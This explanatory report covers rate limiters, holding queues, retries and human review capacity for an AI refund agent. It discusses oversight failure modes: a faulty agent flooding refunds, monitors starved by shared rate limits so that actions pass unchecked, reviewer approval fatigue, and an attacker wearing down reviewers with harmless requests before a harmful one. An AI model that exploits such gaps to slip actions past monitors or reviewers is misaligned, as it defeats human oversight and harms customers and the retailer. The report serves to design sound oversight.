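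Neither Berger nor Whitt studied human reviewers, so applying the result to a person is an inference. A reviewer who takes a minute and a half per refund can easily handle three that arrive together. Reviewers fall behind when a whole morning is busy or a colleague is ill. A holding queue with five places delays refunds by ten minutes at most, so it can smooth out short bursts but can't move much of the morning's work to the afternoon. A queue with 100 places can delay refunds for more than three hours, which is long enough to do that.

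In the refund burst, even a long queue shortens the reviewer's list without reducing the total work. Suppose the reviewer checks refunds only after they leave the limiter. With a bucket of 120 and no queue, almost 120 refunds are on the list within two minutes. With a bucket of 20 and a queue of 100, there are never more than about 20 on the list, because most of the work is waiting in the holding queue, and the reviewer has caught up after two hours. In both cases, the limiter accepts about 125 refunds, which take just over three hours to check.

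Berger and Whitt found an exception when many limited sources feed one server. The relevant time scale then becomes short, and the limiters' queues can help much more. Even then, the server's buffer usually shrank by much less than the total room added in those queues. A reviewer who handles refunds from twenty agents, each with its own limiter, is in a similar position. Holding queues might prevent some of the pile-ups that occur when several agents are busy at once, but giving each agent a queue with ten places would probably shorten the reviewer's longest list by far fewer than the 200 places added.

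Berger and Whitt judged queues by the cost of buffer space before and after the limiter. A retailer also cares when refunds are paid, and would rather have a hundred waiting for review before payment than after it, even if checking them takes just as long.

A designer can also choose where the backlog forms. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a household whose internet provider has a long queue that the household can't control. If the connection carries 1,000 kilobits per second and the household sets its own limiter to 900, the limiter becomes the bottleneck, and ordinary downloads queue there instead. Similarly, the retailer's limiter releases 30 refunds an hour to a reviewer who can check 40. A long backlog then collects in the holding queue, where the retailer can sort it or cancel parts of it before paying out any money.

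### Full queues and standing queues

Blake and colleagues note that a shaper usually has a finite buffer and may discard packets when the buffer is full. They treat a policer as a special case, a shaper with room for zero packets or only a few. Any finite holding queue will end up refusing requests if the overload lasts long enough. If requests arrive at a steady rate *a*, higher than *r*, the time until the first refusal is roughly:

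(b + q) / (a − r)

With a bucket of 20 and a queue of 100, refunds arriving at 40 an hour fill the available room in 12 hours. The faulty agent, at 3,600 an hour, fills it in two minutes. A retailer that delays large bursts will therefore still have to refuse requests when the queue is full, and needs to decide what to tell the agent and the customer when that happens.

An unlimited queue avoids refusals but takes a long time to empty. At the end of the burst it holds 575 refunds, which take 19 hours and 10 minutes to clear at 30 an hour. If the fault starts at 10 a.m. on Monday, a customer whose valid refund enters the queue at 10:10 gets the money at about 5:20 a.m. on Tuesday.

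That calculation assumes that no more refunds arrive. If customers are owed another 20 an hour, the queue shrinks by only ten an hour and takes 57½ hours to empty. If they are owed 30 an hour, the busiest rate the retailer considers normal, the queue never shrinks, so every refund after the ten-minute fault waits more than 19 hours.

Internet engineers met this problem on a large scale and called it bufferbloat. Gettys and Nichols define it in *Bufferbloat* as "the existence of excessively large and frequently full buffers inside the network". Manufacturers and operators had added large buffers all over the internet without much thought. TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, relies on lost packets to detect that it is sending too fast. A large buffer delays the loss, so the sender keeps the buffer full and everyone sharing the connection waits.

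*Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a queue that causes needless delay. A connection can have 20 packets in transit at once, but the sender keeps 25 unacknowledged packets in the network, so the other five wait in a queue. As one leaves, another arrives, and the queue stays at about five packets for as long as the transfer lasts. If the sender allows 30 unacknowledged packets, the queue grows to ten and the data arrives no faster. Engineers call this a standing queue. Unlike a queue that absorbs a short burst and then empties, it only adds delay.

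A queue manager can't rely on average length to identify a standing queue, because a large burst that clears completely can produce the same average as a small queue that never clears. Nichols and colleagues describe a method called CoDel, which measures how long each packet waits and tracks the shortest recent wait. If even one packet passed without waiting, the queue emptied and there is no standing queue. If the shortest wait stays above a target for a set interval, CoDel starts discarding packets. The interval is about 100 milliseconds on the ordinary internet, and the target is 5% to 10% of that.

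A retailer could use the same test with a longer interval. If the shortest wait over a whole day is three hours, the backlog has lasted beyond the morning rush. CoDel's remedy, discarding packets, is harder to copy because it relies on TCP senders slowing down when they lose packets and then resending the missing data. A faulty agent may not slow down, and discarding held refunds at random might cancel one that a customer is owed.

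Separate queues would do less harm. Tahir and colleagues describe shapers that keep several queues and take packets from each in turn. If the retailer runs several agents and gives each its own queue within the shared limit, the faulty agent's backlog would mainly delay its own refunds. If the faulty agent's queue were the only other one in use, a single refund from a healthy agent would wait at most four minutes, even with hundreds of faulty refunds waiting.

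## What model providers do with excess requests and how callers react

The refund agent has to pass two rate limiters. The first belongs to the company that provides the agent's model, which limits how often each customer can call it. The second is the retailer's. If the provider's limit were tight enough, it would slow a faulty agent before it made most of its refund calls. At the limits that providers publish, the refund burst would probably pass without any refusals.

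### Limits on requests and text tokens

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket that refills continuously. Each model or group of models has separate limits on requests, input text tokens and output text tokens per minute. On Start, the lowest standard tier, the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute. On Scale, the highest tier with published limits, they are 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens. New customers may begin below the Start limits.

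At 4,000 requests a minute, a customer could send 240,000 an hour, 6,000 times the 40 refunds that the retailer's reviewer can check in that time. The customer normally reaches the output limit first, because 100,000 text tokens a minute allow only 25 for each of 4,000 requests. An agent that writes 500 text tokens per request could make 200 requests a minute, which is still 300 times the reviewer's pace.

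The faulty refund agent needs much less than that. Suppose each refund takes one request, with 5,000 text tokens of input and 500 of output. At one refund a second, the agent uses 60 requests, 300,000 input text tokens and 30,000 output text tokens a minute, which is within all three limits on the Start tier. The input counted toward the limit would probably be lower, because Anthropic doesn't count text that it reads from a cache of earlier requests, and a refund agent sends the same instructions and refund policy every time.

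Anthropic also has acceleration limits, which it uses to refuse requests when a customer's usage rises sharply. Because these limits compare customers with their own recent use, they could in principle catch an agent that jumps from 30 refunds an hour to one a second. OpenAI's rule of thumb for its own version is that customers who have reached a million input text tokens a minute should raise their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The refund burst would use less than a third of that many tokens a minute.

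Monthly spend caps wouldn't stop the burst either, unless the retailer was already close to its cap. Anthropic sets them at $500 for the Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists half-price rates for Fable 5.2 of $4 per million text tokens of input and $20 per million of output, so at full price the burst would cost about $36. If the average refund is $50, the retailer would pay out $30,000 in the same ten minutes.

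Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any rolling ten-minute period, with a limit of $10 on the first paid tier. If the burst cost $36 on one of Google's models, it would reach this limit after about 170 refunds. On a model at a tenth of the price, the whole burst would cost $3.60 and stay under the limit.

Anthropic limits requests to prevent abuse, reduce accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. OpenAI and Google give similar reasons, including steady performance for everyone. None of them mentions giving people time to review what an agent does. OpenAI comes closest when it advises developers to set a usage limit for each of their own users and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

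According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, the company also moves customers automatically to tiers with higher limits, based on their usage history and account standing, and customers can ask for more once they use half of their current limits. A good payment record can therefore raise an agent's limits even if nobody has checked its work. The Utah prescription pilot, by contrast, loosens supervision only after physicians have checked the system's work.

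### Slower and faster services

When an ordinary request exceeds a limit, all three companies refuse it with error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". They also sell services that delay or downgrade requests.

Batch services have the largest queues. A customer submits a set of requests, and the provider processes them as capacity allows, at half the normal price. Anthropic lets a customer have 200,000 requests waiting on the Start tier, 300,000 on Build and 500,000 on Scale. Most batches finish within an hour. OpenAI's Batch API accepts up to 50,000 requests per batch. Google measures its queue in text tokens, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it allows five million on the first paid tier and a billion on the third.

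Flexible services are also half price, but the client keeps its connection open while it waits for the answer. Google aims to answer *Flex inference* requests within 1 to 15 minutes and may drop a waiting request if full-price traffic rises.

Priority services downgrade excess requests to standard service. Google charges 75% to 100% more for answers within seconds, and requests above the priority limit get standard speed and price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* may also downgrade requests when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. Normally a label in the response shows which service handled the request, but Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists a known fault that can label a downgraded request "priority".

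| Service | Usual wait | If capacity runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, batch | under an hour | requests expire after 24 hours |
| OpenAI, batch | up to 24 hours | unfinished requests are cancelled |
| Google, flexible | 1 to 15 minutes | error 503 or 429 |
| OpenAI, flexible | longer than standard | error 429 |
| Google, priority | seconds | standard speed and price |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | shorter than standard | standard speed and price |

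Only the priority services automatically handle excess requests more leniently. Customers must choose the batch and flexible services in advance, so a standard request that exceeds its limit returns an error rather than being moved to the batch queue.

The model hasn't yet answered the requests waiting in these queues, so a reviewer would find no refunds to check. A request may contain a customer's complaint, but there is no refund until the model has read the complaint and called the refund tool. A person reading the waiting requests would have to guess what the model was going to do. Reading 200,000 requests at the refund reviewer's pace would also take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

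A better time for review is after the batch finishes. The retailer receives all the results together, so a reviewer could check the refund calls before the retailer's software runs them, but only if someone has built that step. This doesn't work for tools that run on Anthropic's side. Anthropic allows batch requests to use MCP connectors, which link a model directly to outside services through a shared standard, and an action taken through a connector may be complete before the retailer sees any results.

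Stopping a batch can also be slow. Anthropic doesn't let customers change a batch after submitting it. They have to cancel it and submit a new one, and the cancellation may not take effect immediately. After a cancellation, OpenAI allows up to ten minutes for requests in progress to finish, which is as long as the refund burst.

Some businesses that handle money also combine delay with refusal. Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's models, queues five requests above the permitted rate and answers further ones with error 429, much as nginx does. Its limit for private functions is 600 requests a minute, so the five queued requests clear in half a second, too quickly for a person to review them.

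### Output held back for automated checks

Providers sometimes hold back a response until a check has finished. OpenAI may delay the answer to a user whose requests suggest a breach of its policies, and the answer begins to appear only if the check passes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a more routine hold, in which customers by default receive each piece of text only after it has passed the content filters. Customers can get faster output by choosing to receive text before the filters finish, but they may then have to withdraw something a user has already seen.

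These holds let nothing reach the user until the check is complete, as a review window should. They can be short because software does the checking.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks agents for misbehavior while they work, without delaying their actions. An action may be complete before the system identifies a concern. The system can then stop the conversation, but that doesn't undo the action. Depending on how the developer calls the model, the system may only send alerts instead of stopping the agent automatically, and it doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

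According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since October 30, 2026 developers using its Agents API can have a model, instead of a person, approve or deny certain tool requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. A model can keep up with a much faster agent than a person can, but using one doesn't give a person more time to review.

### What happens after a refusal

When the provider refuses a request, the error goes to the client, the conventional software that sends requests for the agent. The model hasn't run, so the client handles the error, usually by waiting and trying again. Anthropic's error usually includes a `retry-after` header with the number of seconds to wait, and earlier retries fail. OpenAI advises clients to treat the `retry-after` value as a minimum, and its software libraries retry many refused requests automatically.

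If a client resubmits refused requests until they succeed, refusal only delays them. Suppose the retailer's limiter refuses the 575 excess refunds and the agent's software resubmits each one until it goes through. All 600 refunds then go out, instead of about 25, and the last goes out after about 19 hours, as it would from an unlimited holding queue.

The queue has moved into the client's memory, where the reviewer can't inspect it. It also loses its order, because each new bucket token goes to whichever attempt arrives next. But this queue can be easier to stop. Switching off the agent's software normally discards any retries in its memory, whereas refunds in the limiter's holding queue still go out unless someone cancels them. This advantage disappears if the client saves its retries across restarts.

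A refusal from the retailer's own gateway can have less predictable effects, because the result of a failed tool call goes back to the model. The model might tell the customer about the delay, call the tool again or look for another tool with a similar effect. The client's retry settings don't determine which of these it does, so the retailer has to test the agent it uses. The wording of the error probably matters too. "Limit reached" doesn't specify whether the model should try again. A more useful error would be "not paid; do not resubmit; an employee will contact the customer", which also gives the model an accurate answer to pass on.

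Clients should not retry every refused request. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly spend cap, the API returns a 429 of the same type as an ordinary rate limit error, but without a waiting time. Every retry fails until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit, yet a client that checks only the 429 status code will keep retrying.

Clients may ignore even a clear instruction to stop. In *Re-synchronization and Controllability of Bursty Service Requests*, Jamjoom, Pillai and Shin tested two network messages that an overloaded web server could send to turn clients away. Both are supposed to make a client abandon its attempt to connect. Windows computers ignored the first message. When they received the second, they tried again immediately and gave up only after three or four attempts in total.

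### Retry storms

Retries add the most traffic when a system has the least room for it. Clients can limit the damage with exponential backoff, which means doubling the wait after each failure. If the first wait is *d*, the *n*-th retry comes at:

d × (2ⁿ − 1) after the first refusal

With a first wait of five seconds, a client makes nine retries in the first hour, compared with 720 if it retried every five seconds. The 575 refused refunds would therefore lead to about 5,000 attempts in an hour rather than more than 400,000, although only 30 refunds can pass in either case.

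Backoff alone doesn't prevent refused requests from returning together. Jamjoom and colleagues found that this happens when a server drops a burst of connection requests. Most clients at the time tried again three seconds after sending the first request. The retries therefore reached the server about three seconds after the originals, however far away the clients were, and the server might drop them all again. The researchers connected 22 Windows 2000 computers, one at a time, to a laptop that dropped every connection request, to measure how closely the waits matched. They inferred the behaviour of whole bursts from measurements like these because ordinary server logs don't record dropped requests.

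The usual remedy is jitter, a random addition to each wait. If 100 clients all wait exactly five seconds, their requests arrive together, but if each picks a random wait between zero and ten seconds, about ten arrive per second. OpenAI recommends jitter, and AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* recommends it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The sample code in Google's guide to its flexible service waits five seconds and then ten, with no random part, so copies refused at the same moment would retry almost together.

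After a third failure, that sample code sends the request to the standard service at full price. OpenAI suggests the same step for customers who care more about completing the request than about its cost. This is sensible for those customers, but it means a slow service delays only callers who are willing to wait.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If an application makes up to six attempts and the library beneath it turns each one into three, a single task, such as a refund, can produce 18 requests. OpenAI warns about these nested loops and advises developers to switch one off or count the attempts from both towards a single limit. It also counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a client that keeps resending can stay blocked for longer. Turner's leaky bucket would have the same effect if implemented exactly as described.

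In the worst case, an overload continues after its cause has gone. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and clients normally send 80. A brief fault creates such a long queue that every answer arrives after the client has stopped waiting. If each client tries three times before giving up, the same demand now produces 240 requests a second. The server uses its whole capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for, so the queue doesn't shrink. Engineers call this a metastable failure. To end it, someone usually has to block some of the traffic or empty the queue.

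A server that refuses excess requests early can answer the ones it accepts in time, provided that refusing takes little work. Jamjoom and colleagues proposed a limiter that estimates its future capacity and admits only the part of a burst that it expects to serve. It rejects the rest outright so that those clients don't keep retrying. To decide how much to reject, they assigned each request a penalty that rises with its delay and each rejection a fixed penalty, and aimed to minimize the total.

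The retailer could make a similar calculation. If an hour's wait costs it $1 in goodwill and a refusal costs $5, it should refuse any refund that would wait more than five hours. If many refunds arrive together, that means refusing every refund after the 170th under the refund limiter. The model treats delay purely as a loss, which makes sense for a web server, but a retailer that uses the delay to check refunds benefits from some of it.

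### Time-outs, duplicates and stale refunds

A limiter can delay a request only as long as the caller will wait. Jamjoom and colleagues point out that holding a request beyond the client's time-out has much the same effect on the client as dropping it. OpenAI's libraries time out after ten minutes by default and retry twice if the server reports a time-out. Google recommends a time-out of at least ten minutes for its flexible service, and OpenAI's examples for its equivalent service use 15 minutes.

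If many refunds reach the refund limiter together, the 25th waits ten minutes and every later one waits longer. Suppose the retailer's payment client gives up after ten minutes and resubmits each refund twice. With an unlimited holding queue, the 575 excess refunds become about 1,700 entries, which take about 57 hours to release, and some customers could receive the same refund three times.

Duplicates also use up the reviewer's time, which can cause a metastable failure in the review queue. On a busy day, 30 refunds arrive per hour and the reviewer can check 40. If a backlog makes the wait longer than the client's time-out and the client resubmits every refund once, 60 entries arrive per hour. The queue then grows by 20 entries an hour, even though customers are making no more complaints than usual.

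An idempotency key, a unique identifier that the client attaches to each intended refund, prevents most duplicates. The payment system stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. A holding queue can use the same key to recognise a refund that is already waiting, so the reviewer sees it only once.

The key has to identify the refund, not the attempt. If the model writes a new key each time it calls the tool, a second call for the same refund looks like a different one. The gateway can avoid this by building the key from the order and complaint numbers. The payment system should also reject a repeated key if the amount has changed, because the request is then no longer a copy of the first. Wang and colleagues mention agents that repeated payments after being restored. Keys would have prevented this if the agents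 had kept the same ones after the restart. Keys don't prevent a wrong refund that the agent requests only once.

A refund that was correct when requested can also become wrong while it waits. During a 19-hour delay, an employee might refund the customer by phone, or the customer might accept a replacement. The providers' batch services limit this problem by dropping requests not completed within 24 hours. The retailer could similarly set an expiry time for each held refund and have the payment system recheck the order just before paying.

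### Telling the agent that a refund is waiting

The gateway can avoid a time-out by replying at once that it has accepted the refund but hasn't paid it yet. The standard web status code for this is 202, "Accepted". The client gets a reference number it can use to check progress.

OpenAI's background mode handles long model responses this way. The first reply contains an identifier and a status such as "queued". The client then checks the status every few seconds until the work reaches a final state. It can cancel the work before then. Cancelling twice is harmless because the second request returns the final result. If the client loses its connection, the work continues.

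A retailer that builds a similar system for refunds needs to test cancellation carefully. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) reported cancelling a background request within a second and seeing its status change to "cancelled", then to "completed" a few minutes later. This is one user's question on a support forum, so it is weak evidence of a general fault, but the same behaviour in a refund system would pay out a refund that a reviewer had stopped.

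The agent can also carry on with other work while a refund waits. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced asynchronous tool calls, which let its GPT-6 Astra model continue while the application runs a tool. Another new feature lets a person or program send further instructions while the model is working. A reviewer who notices a pattern of wrong refunds could use it to correct the agent.

However, asynchronous calls remove a useful effect called backpressure, in which a caller slows down because it has to wait for each request. Suppose the refund agent handles complaints one at a time and waits for each refund before starting the next. The first 20 refunds go through, and the agent then stops at the 21st until the limiter releases it. The queue never contains more than one refund, and the faulty agent itself slows to 30 refunds an hour. If the gateway instead replies immediately that each refund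 is waiting, the agent continues at one a second and fills the queue.

The retailer can slow the agents down again, to some extent, by limiting how many refunds each one may have waiting. The reply to the agent should also make clear that the money has not been paid yet, or the agent may tell the customer that the refund is complete.

### One allowance for an agent and its monitor

Some operators use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. The monitor's requests may count towards the same rate limit as the agent's. Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, so heavy use by the agents can cause it to refuse the monitor's requests with error 429. This is an inference from how the limits work, not a reported incident.

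Suppose a retailer's agents and their monitor all use Claude Fable 5.2 on the Start tier, which permits 100,000 output tokens a minute. The agents use 95,000 of these, which leaves 5,000 for the monitor. If the monitor writes 200 tokens about each action, it can check only 25 actions a minute. When the agents take 60 actions a minute, the other 35 wait or go unchecked. If the gateway lets actions through whenever the monitor fails to answer, then during a burst, when checks are most needed, more actions go through unchecked.

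The simplest solution is to run the monitor on a model with a separate limit. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, has its own limits, while the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 share one set. Anthropic also lets a customer divide its account into workspaces and cap each one. If the retailer caps the agents' workspace at 80,000 output text tokens a minute, the monitor has 20,000 left, enough to check 100 actions. Google applies limits to each project, so giving the monitor its own project would have the same effect. OpenAI limits both projects and whole organisations, and some of its model families share a limit, so a separate project may not be enough.

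A monthly spend cap can still stop the monitor, because Anthropic refuses all requests from an organisation that has reached its cap. The agents stop too, but refund calls the application has already received can go through without the monitor checking them.

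## How many actions a human reviewer can check

A human reviewer has an allowance too, measured in minutes of attention. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on how patent offices, courts and journals could cope with a flood of AI-written submissions, gives a condition that careful review has to meet:

volume × review effort per item ≤ review effort available

The retailer's reviewer spends a minute and a half on each refund, so 30 refunds an hour take 45 minutes of every 60. Utilisation, the review time needed divided by the time available, is therefore 75%. At 60 refunds an hour it would be 150%, and the reviewer could check only two thirds of the refunds properly, spend one minute on each, or let a backlog build up.

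### What delay does to the workload

Delay moves review work to a later hour, which helps only if the reviewer has time to spare in that hour. Suppose ten customers complain every hour, day and night, and the reviewer works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. At 9 a.m., 160 refunds are waiting. The reviewer checks 40 an hour while ten more arrive, and catches up at 2:20 p.m. At 15 complaints an hour, 360 refunds arrive each day but the reviewer can check only 320, so the backlog grows by 40 a day, however long the retailer holds the refunds.

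If ordinary business continues at 30 refunds an hour, the reviewer has time for only ten extra checks an hour, and checking the burst of 600 takes 60 working hours instead of 15. To shorten that time, the retailer has to refuse some refunds, check only a sample, or let software clear some of them without a person. The figures in the table are for an agent that doesn't resubmit refused refunds and a reviewer who can open the holding queue.

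| Treatment of the burst | Refunds to check | Working hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the excess and check everything | 600 | 60 |
| Refuse the excess | about 25 | 2½ |
| Check a random 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Let software clear 80% and check the rest | 120 | 12 |

Each way of saving review time has a drawback. Refusing excess requests blocks refunds that customers are owed, sampling leaves most wrong refunds undetected, and the accuracy of automatic clearance depends on the software.

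A company can also limit its reviewers' hours and let the unfinished work wait. Naito proves that such a cap protects the reviewers but not the people waiting. If the work admitted exceeds the cap on average, the backlog and the wait both grow without limit.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, a retailer with 30 refunds an hour to review and capacity for 40 reaches its limit in about 13 months, and doubling the capacity postpones that by 2.6 years. Naito's argument applies to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, and its growth rates are assumptions. The number of refunds normally rises and falls with sales, although customers with their own AI agents might file more complaints.

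### How long an action waits for a check

Refunds have to wait even when utilisation is well below 100%, because several may arrive while the reviewer is busy. The simplest standard model in queueing theory, M/M/1, has one reviewer, refunds that arrive independently of one another, and checks whose length varies widely around an average. If λ refunds arrive per hour and the reviewer can check μ, the average wait before a check starts is:

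wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With μ = 40 and λ = 30, the long-run average wait is 30 ÷ (40 × 10) = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes. At 38 refunds an hour, it is 28.5 minutes. About a quarter more work makes the average wait more than six times as long because the reviewer has so little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 38 an hour, the queue takes several working days to settle, so waits on any one day may be much shorter or longer than the average.

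A retailer that holds every refund for a fixed time also needs to know how many will wait longer than that. In the same model, the chance that a refund waits more than *t* hours for its check is:

(λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

If each refund is held for half an hour and 30 arrive per hour, about 0.5% are still waiting for the reviewer when the hold ends. At 38 per hour, about 35% are still waiting, and what happens to them depends on the rule for actions that nobody has decided on in time.

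With several reviewers who share one list, the standard formula is Erlang C, after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It first gives the probability *P* that a new refund finds all *c* reviewers busy. With *a* = λ/μ:

X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

P = X / (X + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!)

wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Suppose two agents each produce 30 refunds an hour and each has its own reviewer. Refunds wait an average of 4.5 minutes in each queue. If the two reviewers instead share one queue of 60 refunds an hour, *a* is 1.5, *P* is about 64%, and the average wait falls to 1.9 minutes. The reviewers do the same total amount of work, but neither sits idle while refunds wait for the other.

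The length of the checks also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which covers one reviewer and any distribution of checking times, to people who review AI output:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + cₛ²)/2 × average checking time

Here ρ is the utilisation and cₛ² is the variance of checking times divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if every check takes equally long and one in the M/M/1 model. At 30 refunds an hour, the wait is 2.25 minutes if every check takes exactly 90 seconds. If 95% of checks take one minute and 5% take eleven, the average is still 90 seconds, but the wait rises to seven minutes.

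Errors that reviewers miss can produce this kind of variation, because someone has to repair them later. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes a long time to repair later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortens the wait only when the manual system is already close to its limit.

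Kingman's approximation extends the formula to arrivals that are more regular or less regular than in M/M/1. It replaces the 1 in (1 + cₛ²) with cₐ², the same measure of variation applied to the gaps between arrivals. If a limiter releases refunds at perfectly even intervals, cₐ² is zero and the M/M/1 wait halves.

| Refunds per hour | Utilisation, one reviewer | Wait with random arrivals | Wait with even arrivals (approximate) | Wait with two reviewers, random arrivals |
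|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 0.75 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 2.25 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 6.75 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes | 14.25 minutes | 26 seconds |

Refunds must wait in a holding queue to be released at even intervals, and this wait can be longer than the time saved in the review queue. Suppose 30 refunds an hour arrive at random and the holding queue releases at most 35 an hour, evenly spaced. By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, the average refund waits 5.1 minutes in the holding queue, but this saves less than three minutes in the review queue. This fits Berger and Whitt's finding that spacing helps the next server less than one might expect.

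### Checking fewer actions, and each less closely

So far the reviewer has given every refund the same attention, however long the list. Bartolucci and Vivo also work out what a rational reviewer would do. Suppose an AI output has probability *p* of containing an error, and an error that escapes costs *K*. Checking for *t* minutes shrinks the remaining risk by a factor of e^(−κt), where κ measures how effective the checking is. Each minute also has a cost θ, because it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer wants to minimize:

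θt + K × p × e^(−κt)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

t = (1/κ) × ln(κKp/θ)

If *p* is below θ/(κK), this time would be negative, so the reviewer does best to skip the check. A longer queue raises θ, which raises this threshold and shortens the remaining checks.

Suppose a wrong refund costs $50 and each minute the refund reviewer spends checking halves the remaining risk. In a quiet hour, when a minute of the reviewer's time costs $1, the reviewer checks every refund with a risk above 2.9% and spends 2.8 minutes on one with a 20% risk. In a busy hour, when a minute costs $5, the reviewer checks only refunds with a risk above 14% and spends 28 seconds on one with a 20% risk.

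Bartolucci and Vivo find that the threshold can rise even as more outputs need checking. Risky drafts take longer to review and cause more repairs, and both lengthen the queue. In their numerical example, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The result applies to an ideal reviewer and was not observed in real ones, but it means scrutiny can fall even when reviewers are not lazy or tired.

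Refusing excess requests shortens the queue, so each minute a reviewer spends on one request holds up fewer others. Delaying the excess also lets the reviewer take more time, but only if waiting does little harm. For example, if customers don't mind getting their money tomorrow, the reviewer has no reason to hurry even when the queue is long.

The way accuracy rises with review time also matters. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the first seconds of a check are the most useful, so even a quick glance helps. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010), written with surveillance camera operators in mind, instead uses an S-shaped curve from psychology, in which a person has little chance of a correct decision until some critical time and a much better chance after it. With a fixed amount of time, the best policy is then to skip some tasks and divide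 the time equally among the rest. In one example with ten tasks and 30 seconds, the operator skips six tasks and spends 7.5 seconds on each of the other four.

A reviewer with limited time can catch more errors by checking fewer actions more carefully. Suppose 100 refunds arrive and the reviewer has one hour. A 36-second check spots 20% of wrong refunds, and a 90-second check spots 90%. Checking all 100 for 36 seconds each would catch 20% of the wrong refunds on average, while checking a random 40 for 90 seconds each would catch 36%.

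In the model from Srivastava and colleagues, skipping a task forfeits its reward but does no other harm. Skipping a refund is safe only if the retailer then refuses or cancels it. If the retailer instead pays skipped refunds when their hold ends, 60 payments go out unchecked even if the reviewer makes the best use of the hour.

### When more review lets more harm through

Reviewers also get tired, and sending tired reviewers more actions could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted towards difficult cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard, software that decides which actions a person should see, gave each action a risk score and passed on those above a threshold.

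The labels themselves were open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe.

The simulated human reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, the chance is 100% for the first 50 actions and 20% from the 90th onwards.

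If the guard sends the reviewer few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it sends nearly all of them, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. In a simulation with a reviewer capacity of 50, the best policy sends 72% of actions to the reviewer and lets through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action is sent. With a capacity of ten, 56% of dangerous actions get through under the best policy and 69% when every action is sent. In the same simulation, an attacker can exhaust the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one, but this takes longer if the guard passes on fewer routine actions.

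The simulation used no human reviewers. The peak in safety follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and the numbers come from a small set of deliberately hard cases. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so holding actions until the next morning would make no difference in the simulation.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulates tired reviewers, and the ranking of policies in those simulations changes with the assumptions about fatigue. Asking people less often helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. A token bucket cuts the number of refunds that reach the reviewer, but it doesn't select the important ones.

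### How people respond to approval requests

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look closely at larger and less frequent decisions.

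In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

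Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful at work. Still, the early figure casts doubt on Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. If people miss most dangerous commands even at the start, sending them fewer requests only partly solves the problem.

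*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

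Developers approve commands in the middle of their own work and want the agent to continue, whereas the retailer pays its refund reviewer to find mistakes. The reviewer may therefore feel less pressure to approve, but a long run of valid refunds could produce the same habit of approving.
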